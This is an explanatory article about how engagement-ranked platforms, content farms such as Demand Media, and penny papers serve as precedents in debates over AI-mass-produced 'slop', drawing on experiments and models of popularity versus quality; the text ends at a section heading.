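# Content farms and popularity-driven platforms as precedents for AI mass production of creative works

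## Background: how online platforms rank and pay for creative works

Online platforms such as Amazon's Kindle store, YouTube, Spotify and TikTok let almost anyone publish a book, a video or a song. They use counts of user activity to decide which works to show and how much each one earns. This arrangement took shape mostly after 2005. It gave many creators a first audience, and it gave businesses a reason to produce works in bulk, tailored to those counts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made bulk production far cheaper since 2022. Both critics and defenders of works made largely by such software now cite this earlier history.

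### From gatekeepers to open upload

For most of the twentieth century, a creator who wanted a large audience first had to persuade a gatekeeper, meaning a person or firm that chooses which works to publish, such as an editor, publisher or record label. Paul Hirsch's *Cultural Industries Revisited* (2000) describes gatekeepers and distributors as the critical link between artists and the public. Gatekeepers' mistakes were expensive. To release an album, a record label signed an artist, paid for the recording, made a video, secured radio play and shipped discs to shops. Joel Waldfogel's *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (2017) cites an industry estimate that this cost $1 million for a new artist, and most releases failed. Authors needed an agent to convince an editor, and agents rejected most manuscripts.

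Digital tools cut the cost of nearly every step in making and selling creative works. A musician with an inexpensive microphone and a computer could make a passable recording and put it on iTunes for about $10, by Waldfogel's account. Cameras good enough for a commercial film became available at roughly 1 percent of the old price. From 2007, an author could upload a manuscript to Amazon and sell it in several countries without an agent, an editor or a publisher. Promotion remained hard because online shops have little reason to reject files that cost almost nothing to stock, while readers have limited time. Malik, Rathee and colleagues (2025), in *Kingdom or fandom?*, caution that bypassing gatekeepers suits some works better than others, because novel work often needs someone to curate it.

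The main openings came within a few years of one another, and ranked feeds and generative AI followed:

- **2006:** Demand Media, which would commission articles to match what people typed into search engines, bought the how-to site eHow.
- **2007:** Amazon opened Kindle publishing to any author with a manuscript.
- **2007:** YouTube, which had taken uploads since 2005, began sharing advertising income with some of its uploaders.
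- **2008:** Spotify launched its music streaming service in Europe.
- **2010–2018:** Social feeds moved to ranking by predicted response, with Twitter's ranked feed and TikTok both arriving in 2016.
- **2022:** Image generators and then ChatGPT reached the public; monthly ebook releases on Amazon had roughly tripled by late 2025, as the NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports.

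### Admitting, ranking and paying

A platform admits a work, ranks it against others, and pays for it. Upload platforms usually do little more than check for banned or infringing material before admitting a work. Platforms rank works through search results, bestseller lists and, increasingly, recommendation systems, which are software that chooses which works each user sees.

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains how large recommendation systems work. The software first makes a quick, rough selection of a few hundred candidates from everything on the platform. It then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one, mostly from how people with similar histories responded to similar items. It sorts the candidates by that prediction and makes some adjustments, such as keeping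 one prolific account from filling the screen. YouTube's version predicts how long the user will watch, while Facebook's has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. On most platforms users respond to fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts, and even on TikTok they respond to only a little over 5 percent. The individual predictions are therefore poor, but over millions of users they still determine which works spread.

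Engagement measures count what users do with a work, such as clicks, likes, comments, streams, minutes watched and pages read. Platforms rely on them because they are available immediately and for every item. A company also wants users who come back for years, but no one can trace that outcome to a single recommendation. Platforms therefore use engagement as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for a goal that is hard to measure.

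Platforms also pay according to use, but the rules vary by platform. Amazon pays a self-published author a royalty on each sale. YouTube shares the income from advertisements that run with a video. Kindle Unlimited and the music streaming services divide a fixed pool of subscription money among works in proportion to their use, so a larger share for one work leaves less for the others.

Admission, ranking and payment are worth considering separately because a platform can tighten one without changing the others. Narayanan simulated a post that would normally have reached most of a network. Making each user 10 percent less likely to see the post barely changed its reach, but making them 20 percent less likely cut its reach to a tenth, even though the platform had admitted the post and never removed it. Similarly, a million bad uploads do little harm if nobody sees them and they earn no money,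 so the number of uploads is weak evidence of harm unless we also know who saw the works and how much they earned.

### Quality, and the word "slop"

Waldfogel remarks that nobody can measure the quality of creative works directly. Researchers use four substitutes:

- **Usage:** how many people buy, play or read a work, and for how long.
- **User ratings:** the scores that users give it, such as stars.
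- **Users' considered judgement:** what users think of it on reflection, for instance when a survey asks whether it was worth their time.
- **Expert judgement:** the verdict of critics, editors or prize juries.

These tests can disagree about the same work, and their names can mislead. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, by Reimers and Waldfogel, measures a book's quality mainly by how many readers have rated it. This is a test of usage, which they checked against estimated sales, because a thousand one-star ratings would count in the book's favour. Netflix's early recommendations instead aimed at films that a user would score highly on a scale of one to five. In 2021, Facebook tried to measure something closer to considered judgement by surveying users on which posts were good or bad for the world. Usage has a particular weakness as a test in debates about platforms,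 because a system that ranks works by engagement will tend to look successful when it is also judged by engagement.

"Slop" is a disparaging word for low-quality works that people mass-produce with AI. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025, and Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025) quotes a definition that begins "digital content of low quality". The term's boundaries are unclear. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found no definition clear enough to measure against, and notes that readers see slop in some human writing but not in some AI writing. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) defines slop by family resemblance, with three typical features: superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than the result would otherwise need, and suitability for mass production.

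Whether a work is judged good or bad depends on the test. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated video in which a poor ginger cat loses his partner to a rich white cat. An oddly drawn third leg appears in the rich cat's car, but the video has 186.5 million views, which makes it one of the more successful short films ever made when measured by usage.

### Cheap print before the internet

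Cheap mass-produced writing is much older than the web. In the early 1830s an American newspaper usually cost six cents, and the most successful weeklies sold perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 copies an issue, according to Big Think's *The 1835 moon hoax*. Benjamin Day launched the New York Sun at one cent in September 1833, and by December the paper was announcing a daily circulation of nearly 4,000, according to O'Brien's *The story of the Sun, New York, 1833-1918*. Penny papers depended on advertising, which brought in more money as circulation rose, so editors chose whatever would sell the most copies. The University of Illinois Library contrasts this with the party loyalties that had guided earlier papers. In 1835 the Sun ran a six-part series about bat-winged people on the moon, and most rival editors reprinted it as their own. Much of what papers copied from one another was more ordinary. Wright's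 *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think* describes recipes, trivia and homespun wisdom that editors lightly rewrote to fill a few column inches. Pulp magazines, named after the cheap wood-pulp paper they were printed on, did something similar with fiction. Frank Munsey's Argosy, by many accounts the first of them, grew in six years from a few thousand copies a month to over half a million, according to the Pulp Magazines Project's *Frank Munsey's The Argosy, October 1896*. The pulps also produced Dashiell Hammett and Raymond Chandler. Newspapers and pulps made more money from popular work, as online platforms do, but differed in that an editor still chose what went on every page.

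### The argument from precedent

People who cite this history as a warning about AI rarely spell the reasoning out. In full it has five premises:

1. Cheap entry multiplies works.
2. Platforms rank and pay by popularity, so producers make what scores.
3. Popularity measures part from quality.
4. The added works take attention and income from better ones.
5. Generative AI repeats these conditions on a larger scale.

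Therefore creative ecosystems get worse, unless ranking and payment change.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. MusicBrainz, an online music database, lists about 50,000 new songs for 1988 and almost 350,000 for 2007, both before streaming.

Premise 2 concerns what platforms reward and how producers respond. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Producers' response depends as much on how unevenly success is distributed as on what platforms measure. Narayanan cites a 2022 study of TikTok in which the top fifth of an account's videos drew 76 percent of its views, and the most popular video had on average 64 times the views of the median one. A creator who cannot tell which video will be a hit has good reason to make more videos,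 even if each is somewhat worse.

Anyone who judges quality by usage will reject premise 3 almost by definition, so the premise needs one of the other tests of quality or some measure of the work itself. *Beyond Likes* (2025) reviews scholars' criticism of the assumption that high engagement means high value, including the complaint that engagement favours whatever stirs strong emotion. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) compared 13 recommendation systems and found that their picks were about as deep as a random selection, on the researchers' own scale. This result is weaker than a finding that engagement reduces the reach of deeper work, but it is enough for the argument, because a producer trying to limit spending will leave out depth if it takes effort and earns no extra reach.

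The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If that premise is false, poor works can pile up unseen without affecting the good ones. When a platform pays creators from a shared pool, new works almost automatically reduce what the others earn. Elsewhere the loss has to be demonstrated, because new works can also bring in new readers or fill time that nobody would have spent on the older ones. Researchers whose findings Krass summarises for MIT hold that AI-written books have already taken revenue and top sales ranks through volume alone.

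Premise 5 likens generative AI to digitization, but the two are only partly alike. Digitization mostly made equipment and distribution cheaper, and somebody still had to write the book, whereas generative AI lowers the cost of the writing itself.

The "unless" at the end matters because, on this argument, the damage comes through ranking and payment, so a platform could in principle fix it by changing those without excluding new creators. Wright, who draws the parallel with the penny press more directly than most, expects a gentler outcome. In Wright's account, cheap recycled copy eventually stopped being profitable, the Sun was lost among its imitators, and better newspapers took their place.

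### The rival reading

Defenders of open publishing accept premise 1 but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about Hollywood that "nobody knows anything", meaning that no one can tell in advance which works will succeed. Waldfogel's 2017 article models this idea. A gatekeeper estimates the appeal of a proposed work as *y′* = *y* + *ε*, where *y* is its true appeal and *ε* is the gatekeeper's error. The work goes ahead only if the estimate exceeds a threshold *T*, which depends on the cost of a release. Digitization lowers the threshold to *T′*, so works with estimates between *T′* and *T* also reach the public.

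How much the public gains from self-publishing depends on how inaccurate sales forecasts are. Suppose a publisher accepts only books it expects to sell at least 10,000 copies, while self-publishing makes a book worth releasing if it is expected to sell 100. If forecasts were perfect, every additional book would sell fewer than 10,000 copies, and readers would gain a long list of minor titles. If forecasts are bad, some books expected to sell 500 copies will sell 50,000, and a publisher would have rejected them. Releasing more books then produces more hits, even if the average book sells fewer copies.

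There is evidence that gatekeepers rejected works that would have sold well. In *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (2022), Waldfogel reports that over a tenth of the titles on USA Today's weekly lists of 150 bestsellers in 2012 had begun as self-published books. In romance the share was over 40 percent. Waldfogel also thinks that Goldman's line is probably too strong if taken literally. It would mean that three times as many works bring three times the sales, which ignores the possibility that readers buy the new book instead of an old one. Premise 4 is about that possibility, so the lottery model alone cannot refute it. The model also measures appeal by sales, so it does not affect premise 3.

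Having more good works helps only if people can find them, so the rival reading also depends on filters catching up. Before digitization, newspapers and magazines published roughly 50,000 book reviews a year. By 2014 the reader site Goodreads held 10 million reviews of 700,000 titles. Recommendation systems can help too. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better recommendations increased overall viewing and moved it away from the biggest titles. This is evidence against the idea that ranking by software must push everyone towards the same few hits, although the experiment again measured success by engagement.

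This side's most appealing examples come from the longer history. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* runs from the hack writers of London's Grub Street, where Samuel Johnson earned a living early in his career, to the B-movie studios that trained Martin Scorsese and Francis Ford Coppola. Kommers and colleagues recall that the critic Clement Greenberg, in a 1939 essay, dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch. The songs are now known as the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has a museum. Such cases show that expert judgement can reverse itself, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because most of the works that critics rightly dismissed have been forgotten.

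## Popularity, engagement and quality: how they come apart

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent, that measures of popularity diverge from quality, covers two separate problems. A popular work may not be the one people would have liked best if they had each chosen alone, a problem mainly for charts and bestseller lists. People also may not want to see the works they click on, watch or reply to, a problem mainly for feeds ranked by predicted engagement.

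### The Music Lab experiments

Nobody can rerun a hit song's release with different early listeners to see whether it would still succeed. To study this question, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several copies of the same small music market. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, were shown 48 songs by unknown bands. They chose songs to play, rated each one they played from one to five stars, and could then download it.

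Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random among eight "worlds". All songs started at zero downloads in every world, and downloads were counted separately in each. The researchers ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2, participants who could see the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

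Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. This measure still relies on usage, but it excludes the influence of other people's choices.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the sorted column. Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

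Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why professionals are so bad at picking hits. If success depends partly on who happens to choose first, no amount of knowledge about the songs will predict it. That complicates the lottery model described earlier, in which a gatekeeper misjudges a work's true appeal, which sales later reveal. If sales also depend on luck, a self-published bestseller does not prove that publishers overlooked a better book, because another book of similar appeal might have done as well with the same early readers. Counts of reader ratings have the same weakness as a measure of quality.

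Social influence is probably stronger in real markets than in the experiment, because advertising, reviews and media attention add to it. The experiment also offered only 48 songs, and participants could not discuss them.

A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), inverted the true popularity of the songs, so that unpopular ones appeared popular, and then let 12,207 participants continue from the false chart. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. Popularity followed appeal less closely than before, and participants downloaded fewer songs in total, which suggests that a platform has a commercial reason to stop producers from faking popularity.

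Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, offer a likely explanation for the recovery. They reanalyzed the Music Lab data, separating the decision to play a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected which songs participants played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A good song low on the chart therefore gets fewer listeners than a bad song at the top, but a larger share of them download it.

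### When an early lead lasts

Later experiments have had conflicting results on how often popularity keeps an inferior option ahead. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a market can correct itself. Many people pick whatever is most popular, but a substantial number pick what they think is best. The choices of this second group narrow the gap in popularity, which gives later people a reason to switch, and the better option can go from a small minority of choices to the lead.

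*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a worse option can stay more popular than a better one. Suppose people choose one after another between option *A* and a better option *B*. Let *d* be the difference between their chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, and let *M* be the increase in *A*'s chance when it moves from just behind to just ahead. If *M* is greater than *d*, *A* can keep its lead indefinitely.

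For example, take *d* = 0.1, so that at equal popularity 45 percent of people choose *A* and 55 percent choose *B*. If *M* = 0.2, then 35 percent choose *A* when it is just behind and 55 percent choose it when it is just ahead. Once *A* gets ahead by luck, most newcomers choose it and its lead lasts. If *B* is much better, say *d* = 0.3 with the same *M*, only 45 percent choose *A* even when it is just ahead, and *B* soon catches up.

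Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the condition against three earlier experiments, on political preferences, factual questions and matters of taste. Inferior options became locked in where *M* exceeded *d*, and rarely elsewhere. Popularity therefore misleads people mostly about works of similar appeal, where they lose little by choosing the slightly worse one. A platform can make the problem worse by sorting a list by sales, which draws attention to tiny leads and so probably increases *M*.

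In all these experiments the options were fixed, whereas real producers respond to what is popular. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,008 participants created options as well as choosing them. Each person looked at up to 12 small black-and-white pixel drawings, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 pixels and added the result to the collection. Their goal was to make a drawing that later participants would pick. The researchers ran 128 such chains for 60 rounds, and in half of them participants could see how often others had picked each drawing.

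Where people saw these counts, the drawings were less varied and success was more unequal. Participants were also more cautious, with 16 percent lower odds of turning a drawing into something fundamentally different and 18 percent higher odds of extending a pattern already in it. A separate group of raters found the drawings less attractive and less creative through the first 48 rounds. After that the gap shrank and may have reversed, although the reversal could be due to chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that small edits slow improvement at first but later protect a drawing that is already good. Making pixel drawings is very different from running a publishing business, but the result supports premise 2, since creators who could see what was popular made drawings that were more alike.

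### Goodhart's law

Charts record what people chose. Most feeds also use engagement measures as targets, which exposes them to Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now usually state the law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

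On a platform, popularity and quality can diverge even if creators don't change their behaviour. If engagement is only a rough guide to value, many of the posts with the highest engagement will be less valuable than their engagement suggests, and the platform spreads those posts furthest. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, many of whom had found that engagement and various quality scores were negatively related. The paper also cites an internal Facebook analysis of posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 percent. Users called these posts "bad for the world" more often, and "good for the world" less often, than the average post.

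The other way is that creators learn what the platform rewards and make more of it.

### A model of clickbait and quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this second process as a game among creators:

1. Each creator decides how much quality, *q*, to put into a work and how many gaming tricks, *g*, such as a sensational headline.
2. The platform looks at the works that a given user would accept and recommends the one with the highest engagement.
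3. The user accepts a work only if its value to them is at least zero, meaning that it is no worse than doing something else.
4. The creator of the recommended work earns 1. Every creator pays their own costs, whether or not anyone sees the work.

Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but quality raises the work's value to the user and tricks lower it. The key assumption is that a creator gets more engagement by spending money on tricks than by spending the same amount on quality.

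Suppose, for example, that a work has quality *q* and uses an amount *g* of tricks to raise engagement. Its engagement is *q* + *g* and its value to the user is 1 + *q* − *g*, so a plain work with no effort and no tricks is worth 1. Each unit of quality costs the creator 0.25. Tricks are free, but creators use them only when they gain something by it.

| Work | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
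|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Crude clickbait | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 (user declines) |
| Honest | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Polished clickbait | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The platform recommends the polished clickbait, although it is worth less to the user than the honest work or even the plain one. Crude clickbait fails because the user declines it. The user tolerates more tricks when quality is higher, one unit at *q* = 0 and three at *q* = 2, so better-made works contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together in their general model, and they found the same pattern in a set of tweets.

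Now suppose two creators compete. Neither will buy more than 4 units of quality, because 4 units cost as much as the prize. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing plans, each picks a quality level at random between 0 and 4 and adds as many tricks as the user will tolerate. Each extra unit of quality raises the chance of winning by a quarter and costs a quarter of the prize, so no level in that range is better than another. The platform shows the higher-quality work, which has an average quality of about 2.7. Its value to the user is always zero, because the tricks cancel out the benefit of the quality.

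If the platform instead recommended works at random, creators would have no reason to make any effort, and the user would get a plain work worth 1. If it could rank by quality alone, creators would compete just as hard but leave out the tricks, and the user would get a work worth about 3.7 on average. Ranking by engagement produces better-made works than random choice but leaves the user worse off.

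This result depends on plain works having some value, since random choice would otherwise have no advantage. It also depends on all users having the same tolerance for tricks, because a work with tricks mild enough for an impatient user leaves some value for a more patient one. Immorlica and colleagues therefore say only that engagement ranking *can* do worse than random choice, not that it usually does.

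In their model, a platform that tries to suppress clickbait by raising the cost of tricks can lower the average quality of what people see, so long as it continues to rank by engagement. Creators produce quality mainly to make up for the tricks, and they must now bear the cost of both. If each unit of tricks in the example costs 0.1 instead of nothing, the most quality that a creator will produce drops from 4 units to about 2.6.

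Users in the model can judge a work before they consume it, so the model doesn't capture misleading headlines, which work because readers discover the deception only after clicking. The model also differs from real feeds because few platforms rank by engagement alone. In a Lawfare essay, veterans of several large platforms argue that ranking systems use many other signals, and that companies that want to last must also look after the health of the platform.

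### The audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together, described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

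The table gives the main results from the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the answers varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
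| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to premise 3. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political choices less. The audit therefore supports the claim that engagement was a poor guide to what people wanted from political posts and a passable guide to what they wanted from other posts, which is narrower than what critics sometimes conclude from it. The audit did not cover books, songs or long videos.

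To test whether users simply like angry posts, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed, so the engagement ranking was showing people more of both than they asked for. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, they could not tell whether a larger pool would have produced a better feed.

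Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on X (formerly Twitter). They asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, the feed algorithm tended to promote those expressing values the user considered less important (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the posts it promoted slightly matched Republicans' values.

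People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that went against their values. People often reply in order to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this weighting explains the mismatch, but they recorded engagement from only 149 people and did not test the mechanism directly. If they are right, a platform could address a good part of the problem by changing which actions it counts, while still ranking by engagement.

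### Feeds ranked by other measures

The simplest alternative is to show the newest posts first. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram tried largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. The content was not clearly better either, since posts from untrustworthy sources took up a 70 percent larger share of what Facebook users saw. This was partly because the normal ranking had been filtering out low-quality posts as well as predicting engagement.

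Chronological feeds are also a less neutral baseline than they appear. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement, shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed. A list of followed accounts therefore partly reflects earlier recommendations and is an imperfect record of what users would have chosen for themselves.

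*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative rankings so far. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the normal feeds, while the others received one of five alternatives that promoted constructive posts, demoted insults and outrage, or added material such as news from reliable outlets.

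Taken together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The effect is small, but the researchers calculate that it would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in hostility. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A platform may therefore be able to rank posts by other criteria while losing little or no engagement.

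However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations on average, and most of the decline came from the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers and affected too few people to change what creators posted. The experiment therefore could not test the clickbait model's most important prediction, that creators would make different works if the platform rewarded different things.

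A well-meant change to a platform can backfire while the rest of the system still learns from engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on a short-video platform with a campaign that showed users videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent. Many users enjoyed celebrity videos, which the recommendation system had been showing them too rarely. The system learned from their response and kept recommending similar material for weeks after the campaign ended. The campaign improved the match between videos and viewers, as measured by usage, but failed to get people to sleep.

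### The charge of paternalism

Some people would say that a platform should not correct any of this. Someone who watches celebrity gossip and skips the documentary has made a choice, and a platform that promotes the documentary anyway puts its staff's taste above the user's. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences", and many trust them more than surveys, because people give up nothing by answering a survey and may say what sounds respectable. The objection is strongest against rankings designed to serve someone else's goal. Most of the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested were designed to reduce polarization, which users had not requested, and users reported slightly worse experiences.

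In the best-known reply, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that people have inconsistent preferences. In their model, people sometimes keep watching on impulse ("system 1") when, on reflection ("system 2"), they would rather stop. If a user who would rather stop has a 90 percent chance each time of being tempted into one more video, they will watch an average of nine unwanted videos. If the chance is 50 percent, they will watch an average of one. A platform that measures only viewing time may conclude that the more tempting videos are better, even if its only goal is the user's welfare.

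In the model, more tempting content can also raise engagement for a while and then drive users to quit. There is some evidence of this kind of reversal. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry ads. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active, so a platform that relied on the first month's results would have misjudged what its users wanted.

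This reply gives platforms a reason to consult users' considered judgement, but some critics of engagement ranking want more than that. It gives no reason to prefer an editor's taste when a user, on reflection, still wants the gossip. Considered judgement is also hard to collect. Few people answer surveys, so platforms train software to predict the answers, and one company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Buttons that let users ask for more or less of something avoid the charge of paternalism almost entirely. The choices people make with them agree well with surveys and quality scores, but most people rarely use them.

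## Content farms: articles made to match search demand

The experiments described so far measured how people responded to existing works. In the late 2000s, several companies began measuring demand before a work existed, by counting how often people searched for a phrase online. They then paid someone a few dollars to write an article matching the phrase. Critics called these companies content farms, and their rise and fall is the precedent people cite most directly when discussing mass production with AI.

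### What makes a content farm

A content farm is a business that makes many cheap works, choosing each one for the traffic and advertising income it is expected to bring. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) found that these companies used different methods but all believed online articles could make money only at a massive scale. About.com had built pages around popular search terms years earlier. Poynter (2010), a journalism institute, links the name "content farm", which the companies disliked, to a December 2009 post by the technology blogger Richard MacManus.

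Content farming overlaps with spam, which is meant to trick the ranking software. In WNYC Studios' *Matt Cutts, Head of Google's Web Spam Team*, Cutts gives the example of white text on a white background, which software can read but visitors can't. But a content farm's article may contain no tricks. A person wrote it, and it addresses the question in its title. Unlike scrapers, which republish text from other sites, content farms pay for new text, even if the writer takes most of the facts from other web pages.

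Content farms are harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial publishers. Magazines also sell advertising and run recipes and travel tips, but their editors choose articles for readers they hope will return. A content farm estimates the income from each article before anyone writes it. Poynter (2009) describes this as working backwards, and contrasts it with a newspaper that uses traffic figures to rearrange its home page. But the websites of USA Today and the San Francisco Chronicle also carried material from Demand Media, the largest content farm.

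### How Demand Media produced an article

Richard Rosenblatt founded Demand Media in 2006 in Santa Monica, California. Its best-known site was eHow, and its main rivals included Yahoo's Associated Content and AOL's Seed. Daniel Roth described Demand's procedure in Wired in 2009, in an article that Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes at length. Roth also explained it on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. It had six steps:

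1. **Find a term.** A program combined data on what people searched for, what advertisers would pay to appear beside those words, and how many web pages already used them. It favoured terms with many searches, high advertising prices and few existing pages.
2. **Refine it.** A second program, the Knowledge Engine, worked out what people wanted to know about the term. It might turn "2009 Chevy Corvette" into "cost of 2009 Corvette".
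3. **Predict its income.** The second program also checked how much earlier titles with similar words had earned. Titles with "how to" did well and those with "history of" did badly. The result was a "lifetime value", the income that Demand expected from an article on the topic.
4. **Write a title.** Freelancers earning 8 cents a title turned the search terms into English. In Roth's example, a string of words about cakes and butterflies became "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating".
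5. **Write the article.** A freelance writer picked the title from a list and wrote the piece for about $15.
6. **Check it.** A copy editor corrected it for $2.50, and software checked it for plagiarism.

In late 2009 Demand was making about 4,000 articles and videos a day this way. By the second quarter of 2010 it had over 10,000 freelancers and was making more than 5,700 a day, according to the prospectus quoted in TheDomains' *Demand Media Files For Its IPO Today* (2010).

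Roth reported that the software's titles brought in five times as much income as those Demand's editors chose. Income depended heavily on what advertisers were selling. Byron Reese, who designed the first program, told Roth that the company's most valuable topic was "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?" Advertisers bid $15 to $20 for each click on such a page, and about 17 percent of visitors clicked, so an average visit was worth at least $2.55 to advertisers, before Google took its share for supplying the ads.

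### The arithmetic of one article

The writer's fee, the copy editing and the title checks come to about $17.70. In 2009, Demand's own sites earned an average of $10.69 for every 1,000 page views, according to the company's annual report for 2011, Demand Media's *Form 10-K*. At that rate an article needed about 1,660 views to cover its cost:

$17.70 ÷ $10.69 × 1,000 ≈ 1,660

Demand estimated that an article had a useful life of 5.1 years, so a typical one could break even with less than one view a day. At $2.55 a visit, the Dallas article would have needed about seven views in total if Demand had kept all the money.

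These figures explain why Demand avoided news. A news story attracts readers for only a few days, so it would have to get its 1,660 views quickly, while instructions for removing a wasp nest can earn small sums for years. Roth also noted that advertisers did not want to pay to appear next to hard news.

Some articles did make money. CNNMoney's *Unprofitable Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) reports that Demand Media calculated a 58 percent rate of return on the eHow articles it published in the third quarter of 2008. Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010) interpreted this as $1.58 back for each dollar spent, but the company's later annual report defines the figure as a yearly rate, which implies a better return. For example, an article that cost $17.70 and earned about $17 at the end of each of its first two years would have a 58 percent rate of return and bring back nearly twice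 its cost.

The company as a whole nevertheless lost money every year:

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Net loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 170.3 | 14.9 |
| 2009 | 198.5 | 22.5 |
| 2010 | 252.9 | 5.3 |
| 2011 | 324.9 | 18.5 |

The rate of return included the cost of making an article and some direct running costs, but not the company's general overheads. In 2011 Demand spent about $135 million on marketing, software development and administration, and over a third of its revenue came from an unrelated business selling internet domain names. Its accounts therefore do not show that content farming was profitable after all costs, even before Google's changes had their full effect.

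### Did people want these articles?

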